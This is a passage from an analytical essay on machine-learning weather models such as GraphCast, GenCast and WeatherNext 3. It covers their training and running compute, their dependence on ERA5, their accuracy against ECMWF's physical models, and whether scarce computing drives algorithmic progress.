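### From one forecast to a range of outcomes

Training a model to minimise squared error tends to blur its forecasts. Suppose a town will get either no rain or 20 mm, with equal chances, depending on a storm's path. A forecast of 10 mm has an expected squared error of 100, while a forecast of 0 or 20 mm has one of 200, so training favours 10 mm even though it is certain to be wrong. Across a whole map, the same averaging smooths out storms and fronts, and the blurring increases with lead time. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast on more steps in a row improved its long-range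 scores but also made its forecasts blurrier.

Weather centres deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF's physical ensemble, ENS, has 50 members. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, produces ensembles with a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it over many passes into one plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different outcome. The many passes make GenCast slow, and a single 15-day forecast takes about 8 minutes on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs).

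WeatherNext 2, Google's 2025 model, and AIFS ENS, ECMWF's own machine-learning ensemble, need only one pass per step. They add random numbers inside the network and train it on a score that rewards a realistic spread, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

Here y is what happened, x is a member's forecast, and the second average runs over pairs of different members. Lower scores are better. In the rain example, an ensemble of two members that both predict 10 mm always scores 10. An ensemble that draws each member at random from the two real possibilities scores 5 on average, so blurring no longer gives the better score.

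Training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes more computing because it needs at least two forecasts for every training example. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, avoided most of the extra work by training on plain error first and switching to CRPS only for a short final stage, which took 15% of the computing. A network that they trained on CRPS from the start, with the same total computing, was 3.4% worse on the measure they tracked.

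### Training compute

Papers on these models usually report chips and days instead of FLOPs. For GraphCast, Lam and colleagues report about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. Google's specification gives that chip a peak rate of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Assuming that training ran at 30% of peak,

32 chips × 2.42 × 10⁶ seconds × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs

The 30% is a guess. If the true figure lies between 10% and 50%, the estimate could be up to three times too high or almost two times too low. The table applies the same calculation to other models, using the manufacturers' 16-bit peak rates.

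The chip counts for Pangu-Weather and the first AIFS come from Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (2022) and ECMWF's *AIFS* (2024). Pangu-Weather has four separately trained networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so its total is four times the figure for one network. The figure for Microsoft's Aurora comes from *One2N* (2026) and covers only the first stage of training. *Otter Weather* (2026) gives the figure for ArchesWeather. Rühling Cachay and colleagues collected the figures for the ensembles of 2024 and 2025. The last two rows come from *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) and *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026).

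| Model | Grid | Chips | Chip-days | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model, 2022 | 1° | A100 | 5.5 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pangu-Weather, 2022 | 0.25° | V100 | 11,520 | 4 × 10²² |
| GraphCast, 2022 | 0.25° | TPU v4 | 896 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| ArchesWeather, 2024 | 1.5° | A100 | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| AIFS, 2024 | 0.25° | A100 | 448 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Aurora, 2024 | 0.25° | A100 | 560 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| GenCast, 2024 | 0.25° | TPU v5 | 160 | 1–2 × 10²¹ |
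| AIFS ENS, 2025 | 0.25° | H100 | 896 | 2 × 10²² |
| WeatherNext 2, 2025 | 0.25° | TPU v5p, v6e | 1,960 | 2–5 × 10²² |
| FourCastNet 3, 2025 | 0.25° | H100 | 3,328 | 9 × 10²² |
| U-Cast, 2026 | 1.5° | H200 | 11.8 | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| WeatherNext 3, 2026 | 0.1° and 0.25° | TPU v4, TPU7x | 5,000 | 2 × 10²³ |
| Sonny-ENS, 2026 | 1.5° | A40 | 2.7 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about which version of a chip was used for training. All the figures leave out failed runs and experiments, which can add a lot to the total.

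Training compute varies by a factor of about 20,000 across machine-learning weather models, and the smallest and largest figures both date from 2026. Parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. According to *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026), the Chinese model FuXi has 4.7 billion parameters, 128 times as many as GraphCast, yet *One2N* lists only about 30 hours on eight A100s for FuXi's first stage of training.

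Cheon reports that Sonny-ENS came within 2.8% of GenCast's average CRPS with less than a hundredth of the training compute. This overstates the algorithmic gain, because Cheon compared the two models on a 1.5° grid. GenCast's 0.25° grid has 36 times as many points, and most of that finer detail doesn't count in the comparison. Cheon also treats a TPU v5 as three A100s, although by peak rates it is worth between 0.6 and 1.5. However, Cheon counts only one of WeatherNext 2's four networks, which understates the gain over that model.

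Machine-learning weather models take far less compute to train than leading language models. Companies now seldom publish the training compute of their largest language models, but the leading ones use well over 10²⁵ FLOPs, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. WeatherNext 3 used about a fiftieth of that threshold, and GraphCast less than a thousandth. Even DeepSeek's V3, which was cheap to train for a leading language model in 2024, took 23 times as many chip-days as WeatherNext 3.

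The networks look much larger when compared with a weather centre's own computing. ECMWF's machine sustains 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it runs the physical model, which is 4.4 × 10²² FLOPs over a full year. Training GraphCast took as many FLOPs as about seven weeks at that rate, and training WeatherNext 3 took as many as nearly five years. The comparison is loose, because the networks use 16-bit numbers and the physical model uses 32-bit or longer ones. Even so, by this count the field that produced the newest weather networks was not short of FLOPs.

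### The cost of a forecast

The usual comparison, of the time and energy needed to run a forecast, strongly favours machine-learning models. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) reports that a ten-day forecast takes about 30 minutes on 128 supercomputer nodes with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, and about one minute on a single TPU with GraphCast. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports a thousandfold energy saving for AIFS over conventional systems.

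The reduction in FLOPs is much smaller. If the 128 nodes have 128 cores each, like those of ECMWF's current machine, they make up about 1.6% of that machine, and half an hour on them takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. GraphCast's minute on a TPU v4, at 30% of peak, takes 5 × 10¹⁵, about an eighth as many. HRES also had a finer grid, of 0.1°. A physical model on GraphCast's grid would need about a sixteenth as many operations as HRES, and fewer than GraphCast, although its forecasts would be worse.

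GraphCast's algorithmic gain in this comparison is about eightfold, or three doublings. Most of the saving in time and energy comes from chips that do low-precision arithmetic efficiently and a program that uses much of their capacity, while the physical model reaches only about 5% of its machine's peak speed. The replication study of neural equation solvers found the same pattern.

GraphCast uses about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ fewer FLOPs per forecast than HRES, so it would have to make some 180,000 forecasts to save as many FLOPs as its training used. That would take about 120 years at four forecasts a day, or two and a half years at a centre that runs a 50-member ensemble four times a day.

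Some networks now also take a lot of computing to run. WeatherNext 3 has 64 members, each of which takes 6.3 minutes on four TPU v5p chips. If Google runs the full ensemble every hour, a year of forecasts takes about 27 chip-years, or more than half as many FLOPs as the training. Sonny-ENS, which uses a much coarser grid, produces a 51-member, 15-day forecast in 69 seconds on one graphics processor.

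### Accuracy against the physical models

In an early test that set the pattern for later ones, Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, which was not in the training data. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time up to ten days. Its error for the 500-hectopascal height was 7–14% lower. Most of the combinations where HRES did better were in the stratosphere, which had the least weight in training.

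A single physical forecast is a weak baseline for a network that blurs its forecasts, so Lam and colleagues applied the best possible blurring filter to both models. GraphCast still outperformed the physical model on 88.0% of the targets. The average of a physical ensemble is a harder baseline, because the members differ in the unpredictable details and averaging removes them. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the standard set of tests for these models, includes it for that reason. In Cheon's figures for 2020, the average of ECMWF's ensemble had 4% less error than HRES at three days for the 500-hectopascal height, and 23% less at ten. GraphCast's lead over HRES at long range is therefore no better than what a physical ensemble already offered, but its lead in the first few days is a real improvement.

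GenCast's comparison was fairer because it set one ensemble against another. It beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

The strongest current results are for WeatherNext 3. Rasp and colleagues trained it on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on all of 2024. For winds, temperatures and other quantities above the ground, its CRPS was about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, equivalent to six more hours of useful forecast. At the historical rate of one day per decade, that gain would have taken two and a half years, but Google achieved it in a little over a year. Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with the second version of AIFS ENS in real time, from July 1 to August 11, 2026. WeatherNext 3's scores above the ground were about 10% better in the first week, but the test was short and the two systems had slightly different reference data.

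### Scoring against the training data

Most of these tests treat ERA5, or ECMWF's daily analysis, as the truth. The networks trained on the same data, so they learn its errors too, and reproducing those errors improves their scores. The tests can also start the network from ERA5, which is not available in time for a real forecast. The table gives Cheon's 2020 CRPS scores against ERA5 (lower is better), which show how much the starting data matter.

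| System | Starting data | 500 hPa, day 1 | 500 hPa, day 10 | Temperature at 2 m, day 1 | Temperature at 2 m, day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ERA5 | 20.2 | 253.6 | 0.209 °C | 0.828 °C |
| GenCast | Operational analysis | 24.9 | 262.6 | 0.400 °C | 0.908 °C |
| Sonny-ENS | ERA5 | 21.6 | 254.6 | 0.269 °C | 0.845 °C |
| ENS (physical) | Operational analysis | 24.1 | 263.8 | 0.396 °C | 0.911 °C |

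When GenCast starts from ERA5, its ten-day forecasts are 4% better than those of ENS for 500-hectopascal geopotential and 9% better for temperature near the ground. When it starts from the data ECMWF would actually have had, both leads shrink to less than 1%, and GenCast is slightly worse than ENS on the first day. GenCast keeps a lead of 7–10% on other measures, such as the temperature about 1.5 km up during the first five days.

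Sonny-ENS beat ENS on 96% of 570 targets in 2022, but the comparison is weakened because only Sonny-ENS started from ERA5. When Cheon started a smaller version from the operational analysis instead, its CRPS rose by 8.8–13.9% on the first day but by less than 1.5% after day ten.

Rasp and colleagues held out 5% of weather stations from training and scored WeatherNext 3 on the airport stations among them. Its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than ENS's at short range. Part of that lead comes from training on readings from the other stations, while ENS got only a correction for altitude. Weather services have corrected their models against station records for decades, so ENS corrected this way would have been a stricter baseline. For wind, where WeatherNext 3 was not trained on station data, its CRPS was about 5% lower at short range, which is probably closer to the improvement in the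 underlying forecast.

### Record heat and physical realism

Another objection is that a network trained on past weather may fail on unprecedented weather. Keisler described the method as interpolation between patterns the network has already seen, and record-breaking weather is by definition outside those patterns.

On July 19, 2022, temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time. In ERA5, the average anomaly over England and northern France was 9.35 °C. Forecasts made five days ahead averaged 8.8 °C for ENS, 8.7 °C for the network behind WeatherNext 2 and 7.7 °C for Sonny-ENS. Over lead times of one to five days, ENS had the best CRPS, 0.33 °C, against 0.52 °C and 0.50 °C for the two networks. This result supports the objection, because both networks had beaten ENS on average that year and Sonny-ENS had the advantage of starting from ERA5.

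One heatwave is too little evidence to judge by, and the machine-learning models did better than ENS on a typhoon the same summer. Five days ahead, ENS placed Typhoon Hinnamnor 351 km from its true position, while WeatherNext 2 was off by 178 km and Sonny-ENS by 112 km. Sonny-ENS also predicts ordinary extremes, such as the warmest 5% of temperatures for the month, better than the long-term average does for more than nine days ahead, but such events are common in the training data. There is even less evidence on heavy rain, because Rasp and colleagues scored nothing above 4 mm in six hours, as heavier falls were too rare for reliable scores.

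CRPS training solved the blurring, but it scores every place separately, so a network can do well at each point while the map as a whole looks wrong. Individual members of WeatherNext 3 show faint hexagons from the network's mesh in their rain maps, and their station temperatures jump every six hours. Both flaws mostly disappear in the ensemble median, which is enough for someone who wants the chance of frost. They matter more to a user who needs a single realistic sequence of weather.

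The networks also have no built-in physical laws. Keisler's network began to form hexagonal patterns after about six days, and U-Cast becomes unstable beyond 20 days. Rühling Cachay and colleagues warn against expecting their model to perform well in conditions unlike its training data, such as a future climate. NeuralGCM, a model from Google, computes the large-scale flow from the physical equations and learns the rest, but it is hard to run on fine grids.

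Cheon best answers the worry about physics by analysing where Sonny-ENS's members diverge. The random changes enter mainly in the tropics, but the differences between members grow fastest along the mid-latitude storm tracks. The map of that growth has a correlation of 0.91 with the Eady growth rate, a standard measure of how quickly storms can develop. Nothing in the training specified this pattern, so the network seems to have learned how errors grow in the real atmosphere, although this doesn't establish that it conserves mass or energy.

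### What forecasters use in late 2026

ECMWF put AIFS into operation in February 2025 and its ensemble version in July 2025, and upgraded the ensemble on May 12, 2026. It runs both beside its physical model and makes the AIFS forecasts available for free (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). In October 2026 it added experimental ten-day forecasts of aerosols and reactive gases (Snell, 2026, *ECMWF introduces AIFS-COMPO, a new AI system for atmospheric composition forecasting*). It added experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead in December (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

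In the United States, NOAA began running global machine-learning models built on GraphCast in December 2025, also alongside its physical model. Google's WeatherNext 3 issues a new forecast every hour, while most global systems issue one every six hours. It can do so because the network takes in satellite images that are about an hour old.

WeatherNext 3 also still needs an estimate of the whole atmosphere from ECMWF, as does AIFS. ECMWF produces that estimate with 4D-Var and its physical model. It is now testing a network that forecasts from observations without this estimate, and its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the work to run the network in real time.

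## The computing behind the training data

AIFS and WeatherNext 3 rely on ECMWF's physical system for the starting point of each forecast, and they were also trained on an archive of that system's past estimates of the atmosphere, mostly the ERA5 reanalysis. Training them took little computing, which could mean that better algorithms replaced a great deal of it, or only that ECMWF had already done most of the computing.

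### How ECMWF made ERA5

ERA5 is based on the forecasting system that ECMWF used in 2016. According to *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, the record now starts in 1940. Most networks train only on the years since 1979, when satellite data became plentiful. For every 12 hours of past weather, the 4D-Var assimilation method corrected a short forecast with that period's observations, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels. An ensemble of ten assimilations on a 63 km grid estimated the uncertainty.

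Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *Global reanalysis* that the number of observations rose from about 750,000 a day in 1979 to 24 million a day at the end of 2018. GraphCast describes each state with about 236 million numbers, or 943 million for the four states in a day, so there was one observation for every 1,250 numbers in 1979 and one for every 40 in 2018. ECMWF's model filled the gaps from its physical equations, so a network trained on ERA5 learns largely from the output of a physical model.

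Hersbach, de Rosnay and colleagues (2018), in *Operational global reanalysis*, describe a drifting buoy whose pressure sensor stuck at 916.9 hectopascals for over a month in 1985. The false readings made the system produce deep storms off Antarctica that never happened. The team also had to rerun parts of the record because of false summer sea ice in the Baltic.

### An estimate of the computing

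The computing has to be estimated from ECMWF's machines and schedule. ECMWF produced the data for 1979 onwards between January 2016 and October 2018. Its two Cray clusters together sustained about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, according to the caption of the photograph *Cray XC40 Ventus at ECMWF*. At that rate, they would have performed 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs over the 33 months. This is an upper limit because the clusters also ran the daily forecasts and ECMWF's research.

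A closer estimate uses the typical job sizes that ECMWF (2017) gave to computer suppliers. One 4D-Var search for the best starting state, on a grid of about 50 km, used 43 nodes of 36 cores each for up to an hour. ERA5 searched on coarser grids. Its main analysis used three, the finest at 78 km, and each of the ten ensemble members used two, the finest at 125 km. If the work grows with the cube of the resolution, these searches took about 56 node-hours for each 12-hour window. The model runs between searches and a ten-day test forecast from each analysis add at most about 50 more node-hours.

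Forty years contain about 29,000 such windows, so the total is roughly 3 million node-hours, or 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is under 2% of what the two clusters could do in 33 months. Reruns, observation processing and output could make the total several times larger. The table compares producing ERA5 with training three of the networks. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) estimated the networks' energy use in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, and the ERA5 energy figure assumes that a node draws 400 watts.

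| | FLOPs | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5, 1979–2018 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1,200,000 kWh |
| Training Keisler's model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 37 kWh |
| Training GraphCast | 1–6 × 10²¹ | 2,900 kWh |
| Training Pangu-Weather | 4 × 10²² | 62,000 kWh |

The estimate of GraphCast's training compute is a range because *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) puts it near 10²¹ FLOPs, a sixth of the estimate that assumes chips running at 30% of peak. The lower figure implies that the chips ran at about 5% of peak, which is plausible because chips running this type of network spend much of their time waiting for memory. If GraphCast's forecasts also run at 5% of peak, each one takes about a fiftieth of the FLOPs of an HRES forecast, instead of an eighth.

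Producing ERA5 took fewer FLOPs than training GraphCast but about 400 times as much energy. The Cray clusters ran weather code on general-purpose processors at about 4% of their peak speed, while the networks were trained on chips designed for low-precision arithmetic. Energy is probably the better measure here, because a FLOP count gives a 16-bit operation on an AI chip the same weight as a 64-bit operation on a Cray.

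### Two ways of charging for ERA5

One way to account for the training data is to add all the computing used to produce ERA5 to the network's total. This raises GraphCast's total FLOPs by 8–50%, but its energy use rises from 2,900 kWh to about 1.2 million kWh. Keisler's model, which seemed to need almost no computing, has a total 14 times as many FLOPs as before.

The other way is to leave out the energy used to produce ERA5, since ECMWF would have made it even if nobody had trained a network on it. ECMWF began producing it six years before Keisler's paper, mainly to monitor the climate, and also uses its reanalyses to calibrate its long-range forecasts. The previous reanalysis, ERA-Interim, had about 40,000 users between 2015 and early 2019. If ERA5's energy were divided equally among that many users, each share would be 30 kWh, slightly less than Keisler's network took to train.

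A group deciding whether to train one more network can reasonably ignore the computing behind the reanalysis, because it has already been done. Counting all of that computing gives a more accurate picture of whether algorithms replaced computing in the field as a whole, because none of these networks could have learned without a reanalysis. But the comparison should then also include the past work behind the physical model. Colfescu and colleagues point out that physical models also require one-off tuning and development, which comparisons usually leave out.

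Even if all of ERA5's computing is counted against the networks, they would save more than that within a few years. In 2017, one member of ECMWF's ensemble took 37 node-hours for a ten-day forecast, so 50 members took 1,850. ERA5 took 3 million node-hours, as much as about 1,600 such ensembles. At two forecasts a day, a centre that replaced its physical ensemble with a network would save that much computing in a little over two years, and other centres that use ERA5 would add their own savings.

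*Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (2026) estimates that neural networks need 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physical model over a year of use, including training. The estimate excludes the energy used to produce the ERA5 reanalysis. If a single centre counted all of that energy as its own, it would save no energy in the first year.

### The starting state

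ERA5 can't supply the starting point for a real-time forecast. Its preliminary version is released two to five days after the date it covers, and its estimate for a given hour uses observations made after that hour. *HealDA* (2026) lists GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 among the models that need a high-quality analysis from a conventional system.

This limits how much computing a weather centre can save. ECMWF's 2017 document describes a package of jobs in the proportions that its computers ran at the time:

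| Job | Cores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecasts | 119,880 | 53% |
| Ensemble of data assimilations | 65,016 | 29% |
| High-resolution forecasts | 39,456 | 18% |

If networks had replaced every forecast in that package, the assimilation would still have had to run, so total computing would have fallen by a factor of only about 3.5. Saving more would require a network that can also replace the assimilation.

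### Forecasting from observations alone

Since about 2024, researchers have been trying to build forecasting networks that train only on observations. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes ECMWF's first attempt, a network that learned to predict future observations from past ones, with no physical model, analysis or reanalysis at any stage. ECMWF's researchers called the results "very preliminary" and declined to guess how well the method would work at longer range. The network's successor, GraphDOP, also trains only on observations.

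Aardvark Weather, which a group led from Cambridge published in 2025, goes from raw observations to a forecast in one program. Its clearest advantage was over the American global model, on a coarse 1.5° grid. It does not need a physical model for its daily forecasts, but its training depended on one because it learned by trying to reproduce ERA5. The journalist Kezia Rice (2025), in *AI-Model Aardvark Forecasts Weather Without the Need for Carbon-Emitting Supercomputers*, was therefore too generous in describing it as faster and more accurate than existing systems, with thousands of times lower emissions.

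According to *FuXiWeather2* (2026), the main weakness of earlier systems is that reanalysis was their only training target. The paper's network trains on both raw observations and reanalysis, so that the observations can correct the reanalysis's errors while the reanalysis keeps the forecasts physically consistent.

Networks that start from observations still trail operational physical systems in global forecasting. Microsoft researchers described a "significant performance gap" in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026). Many of these networks also do not estimate their own uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), which tries to add such an estimate. Results are better over small areas with dense observations. *OMG-HD* (2024) reports that forecasts made from satellite, radar and weather station observations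 were more accurate than those of HRRR, the American high-resolution regional model.

The best networks still get part of their accuracy from 4D-Var and the computing behind it. If a global network trained only on observations matched the physical forecasting system, its computing total would not need to include the computing used to produce ERA5.

### Why the budgets are small

GraphCast trained on six-hourly data from 1979 to 2017, which contains 39 × 365.25 × 4 ≈ 57,000 states. Using all the hourly data raises the count to about 350,000, but the weather changes little from one hour to the next, so the information grows by much less than a factor of six. Each new year adds only 1,461 six-hourly states. Going back to 1940 would roughly double the record, but the added states would be based on far fewer observations.

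Short forecasts also seem fairly easy to learn. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of five designs, including GraphCast, AIFS and Aurora, under the same conditions. Wide, shallow networks did better than narrow, deep ones of the same size, and GraphCast did well even with one round of processing instead of its usual 16. Yu and colleagues suggest that nearly linear models can approximate how the weather changes over six hours.

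They also measured how the error on unseen weather fell during training. For a network that has processed D samples, the loss (the squared error used to score it) followed

loss = α × D^(−β)

with β between 0.34 for the weakest design and 0.51 for Aurora. For Aurora, ten times as many samples cut the loss by a factor of 10^0.51, or 3.2. Within a fixed budget, they found it better to spend extra computing on more samples than on a larger network. But their runs were too short to use up the record. According to Subramanian and colleagues, they stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, before any network had seen the same state twice, so the results show the value of fresh data.

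Earlier results on the effect of more computing were mixed. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Aurora's developers found in 2024 that larger networks were predictably better, while another group, using a coarser grid, found that year that improvement stalled at small network sizes.

Subramanian and colleagues trained versions of the Swin Transformer, a standard image-recognition design, with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters on hourly ERA5 data. For each computing budget from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they tried several combinations of network size and training length to find the best one. With ten times as much computing, the best network was about 3.8 times as large and processed about 2.7 times as many samples.

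The error kept falling as predicted up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With that much computation, a network with 204 million parameters matched GraphCast after about six hours on 32 A100 chips. GraphCast used an estimated 17 times as many FLOPs. This is an algorithmic gain at roughly equal accuracy, achieved in a little over three years, although GraphCast's task was also harder because it predicted 227 quantities at each point instead of 71.

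They then trained two larger networks to see whether the trend would continue.

| Training FLOPs | Parameters | Passes through the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 204 million | about 3 | as predicted |
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 385 million | 6 | worse than predicted |
| 2.25 × 10²¹ | 1.24 billion | 14 | worse than predicted |

Their most likely explanation is overfitting, in which a network learns the particular weather of the training years instead of how weather behaves in general. Measures to reduce overfitting narrowed the gap between the largest network's errors on training data and on unseen data, but its error stayed above the predicted level.

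### Computing, data or the atmosphere itself

In Subramanian and colleagues' largest runs, the error on the training data and the error on unseen data separated, which indicates a shortage of data. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a perfect network with unlimited data could forecast only so far ahead. If that limit were what stopped these networks from improving, the two errors would level off at about the same value. The training step in those runs was also only six hours, much shorter than the time chaos takes to make forecasts useless.

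More training data and computing may help less with ten-day forecasts, because errors that grow from imperfect starting conditions matter more at that range and neither can remove all of them. In Subramanian and colleagues' tests, ten-day forecasts improved with each increase in computing up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but the gains showed signs of levelling off at the largest amounts. The networks were trained mainly on single steps, so the experiments are weaker evidence about long forecasts. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) uses the same designs to study how errors accumulate when a network runs on its own output.

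The limit also applies only to one design trained on one dataset. WeatherNext 3 took almost a hundred times as many FLOPs to train as Subramanian and colleagues' largest run and improved on its predecessor, but it also trained on finer grids, more recent years, and data from outside the reanalysis, such as station readings. More computing can still help if it comes with more data.

### Simulated weather

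One way to get more training data is to simulate weather with a physical model. The model starts from a plausible state and runs freely for decades or centuries, producing plausible storms that never happened. In 2020, Stephan Rasp and Nils Thuerey trained a network on the output of a climate model before training it on ERA5, which reduced overfitting and improved its forecasts. Aurora's developers trained it on more than a million hours of data, including climate simulations. That is about three times as many hours as in the satellite-era part of ERA5.

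Simulated weather doesn't take much computing by the standards of a weather centre. ECMWF's 18 km ensemble model uses 37 node-hours to simulate ten days, so it would need about 1,350 to simulate a year and 1.35 million to simulate a thousand years. The thousand-year simulation would cover 25 times as many years as ERA5 with less than half the estimated computing, because a free-running model has no observations to assimilate.

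A network trained on simulated data also learns the physical model's errors. If rain in the model falls too often and too lightly, the network will forecast rain the same way until training on real weather corrects it. Nobody knows how much simulated data would narrow the gap in Subramanian and colleagues' larger runs. If it closed most of the gap, computing would again limit training, because a centre with a larger machine could produce more and better simulated weather.

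### Small budgets and scarcity

ECMWF's current machine, when running the physical model, performs as many FLOPs in 12 hours as Subramanian and colleagues used in training a model to match GraphCast. Training budgets for weather networks were therefore often small because more computing would have added little with the data available, not because computing was scarce.

More computing should still improve the same centres' physical models, though it will soon stop helping networks trained on ERA5 alone. Colfescu and colleagues examined 159 physical climate models from five generations and found that error fell by 13.5% for each doubling of computing. At that rate, halving the error again would take about 28 times as much computing. The figure includes the effect of better science, which they couldn't separate from that of faster machines. The gains were also very uneven, with the error in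 rainfall falling by only 7% over the whole period.

The compute-scarcity hypothesis predicts large algorithmic gains in fields with little computing power. Weather prediction has plenty, even though these networks take little compute to train. The networks are still an algorithmic gain, but a smaller one than their low training compute implies, because they depend on ERA5 and on daily analyses from the physics-based forecasting system.

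The final training run, however, is only part of the computing a research group uses. Yu and colleagues' experiments took more than 430,000 GPU-hours, over 2,000 times as many as training the single network that matched GraphCast. A university group that has ample computing for one training run may still not have enough for the thousands of trial runs needed to find a better design.

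## Competing explanations compared across the cases

The table below compares the cases. The hardware gains in the first two rows are based on the assumption that computers double in speed every 18 months.

| Case | Computing available | Algorithmic gain | Hardware gain | Held fixed | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson solvers, 1947–84 | Largest computers of the day | 17 million (384 if counted from 1950) | 27 million (7 million) | Grid of 64 points per side | Keyes |
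| Elliptic solvers, 1945–75 | 10⁵ multiplications per second by 1975 | 53,000 (Poisson), 12 billion (general) | 1 million | 0.1% accuracy | Rice |
| Multigrid on TaihuLight, from 1950 | 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at peak | 1,600 | 2 trillion | Grid of 16,384 points per side | Calculated from Ma and colleagues' run |
| Simulating ITER, forecast from 2006 | National supercomputers | 1 billion | 1,000 | One ITER shot | Keyes and Jardin |
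| Magnets, 1970–95 | Supercomputers | 10 million | 1,000 (or 100,000 by Moore's law) | Not stated | Landau |
| ECMWF's model, 1979–2022 | 5 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, rising to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6–12 | 28 million | Resolution | Calculated from ECMWF's figures |
| Forecast accuracy, around 2000 | ECMWF's supercomputers | At least half of the gain in accuracy, including observations | Not separated | Everything except one upgrade | Simmons |
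| Running a weather network, 2022 | One AI chip | 8–50 per forecast | Not separated | Length of the forecast | Calculated from published run times |
| Training a weather network, 2022–26 | 32 AI chips for six hours | 17 | Not estimated | Accuracy, roughly | Subramanian and colleagues |

Where both gains are known, the algorithmic share ranges from about 10% for ECMWF's model to 75% for the ITER forecast. A shortage of computing may have pushed people towards better methods, or faster machines may have made those methods possible. Some problems may leave more room for improvement than others. Advocates of research on algorithms may also have picked the most impressive examples.

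### Scarcity of computing

The simple form of the compute-scarcity hypothesis predicts low algorithmic shares throughout the table, because every field in it had large computers. The best-documented cases fit this prediction, with shares of 9–13% for ECMWF's model (counting only documented savings), about 20% for multigrid on TaihuLight, and 27% for Poisson solvers counted from over-relaxation. All three are below the 40–60% found in optimisation and image recognition. The main exception is Rice's Poisson count, at 40–44%. The higher shares for the general elliptic problem, ITER and magnets depend on calculations that were never run or on an unstated problem size.

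Evidence from language models also provides some support. Mertens and colleagues found that the share of performance explained by scaling among the top models rose from 77% to 88%, while the models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold.

But low algorithmic shares have other causes. Multigrid reached the minimum number of operations, up to a constant, in 1984, while hardware kept improving. A proper test would need a field with little computing, measured in the same way, and the table includes no such field. The weather networks come closest, but their training budgets were small because data was scarce.

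Scarcity could instead mean wanting more computing than one has. Every group in the table wanted a bigger computer, so scarcity in this sense can't explain why one group's algorithms gained a factor of 12 and another's a factor of 10 million. A shortage can still lead directly to a better method, and ECMWF's 1991 upgrade is the clearest example.

### Faster hardware as the source of better algorithms

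In a 2013 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades and that algorithms seemed to have improved at a similar rate, well within a factor of two. This was an apparent coincidence, because huge companies developed the hardware through coordinated internal research, while many small groups of specialists developed the algorithms. Hanson cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms 43,000. He also cited the N-body problem, which concerns many objects attracting one another, where hardware had gained a factor of 10⁷ in 30 years and software 10¹⁰.

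Hanson thought hardware was the most likely common cause. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore on a slow computer. Each faster machine would then let people try more of them. If so, algorithms for single processors should improve more slowly now that single processors have nearly stopped getting faster, while algorithms for parallel machines should keep improving. Hardware research would also be the better use of public money, because better algorithms would follow, if a little later. On June 5 Hanson added another possibility, that people already knew better algorithms whose overhead was too large for small machines.

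The ability to test more ideas on faster machines explains little of the progress in equation solvers. Fedorenko published multigrid in 1964 on the basis of mathematical analysis, and Rice could count the operations of methods that nobody had tested. This explanation fits neural networks for weather prediction better, because nobody can work out on paper which design will forecast best. Yu and colleagues needed more than 430,000 GPU-hours to compare five designs.

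Hanson's addition fits the cases better. Implicit time steps save no computation on a tokamak the size of CDX-U but reduce it by a factor of 100,000 on ITER. ECMWF could introduce 4D-Var only after researchers had reduced the computation it needed and a faster computer had arrived. Multigrid took about 20 years to get from its first publication to its standard form, although lack of computing may not have been the reason.

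Better hardware doesn't always lead to better algorithms. The operation count for solving Poisson's equation, for example, has hardly changed since 1984. The match between algorithmic and hardware gains that Hanson set out to explain may also be partly an accident of problem size, as it was in Keyes's chart.

### Problems that leave room for better methods

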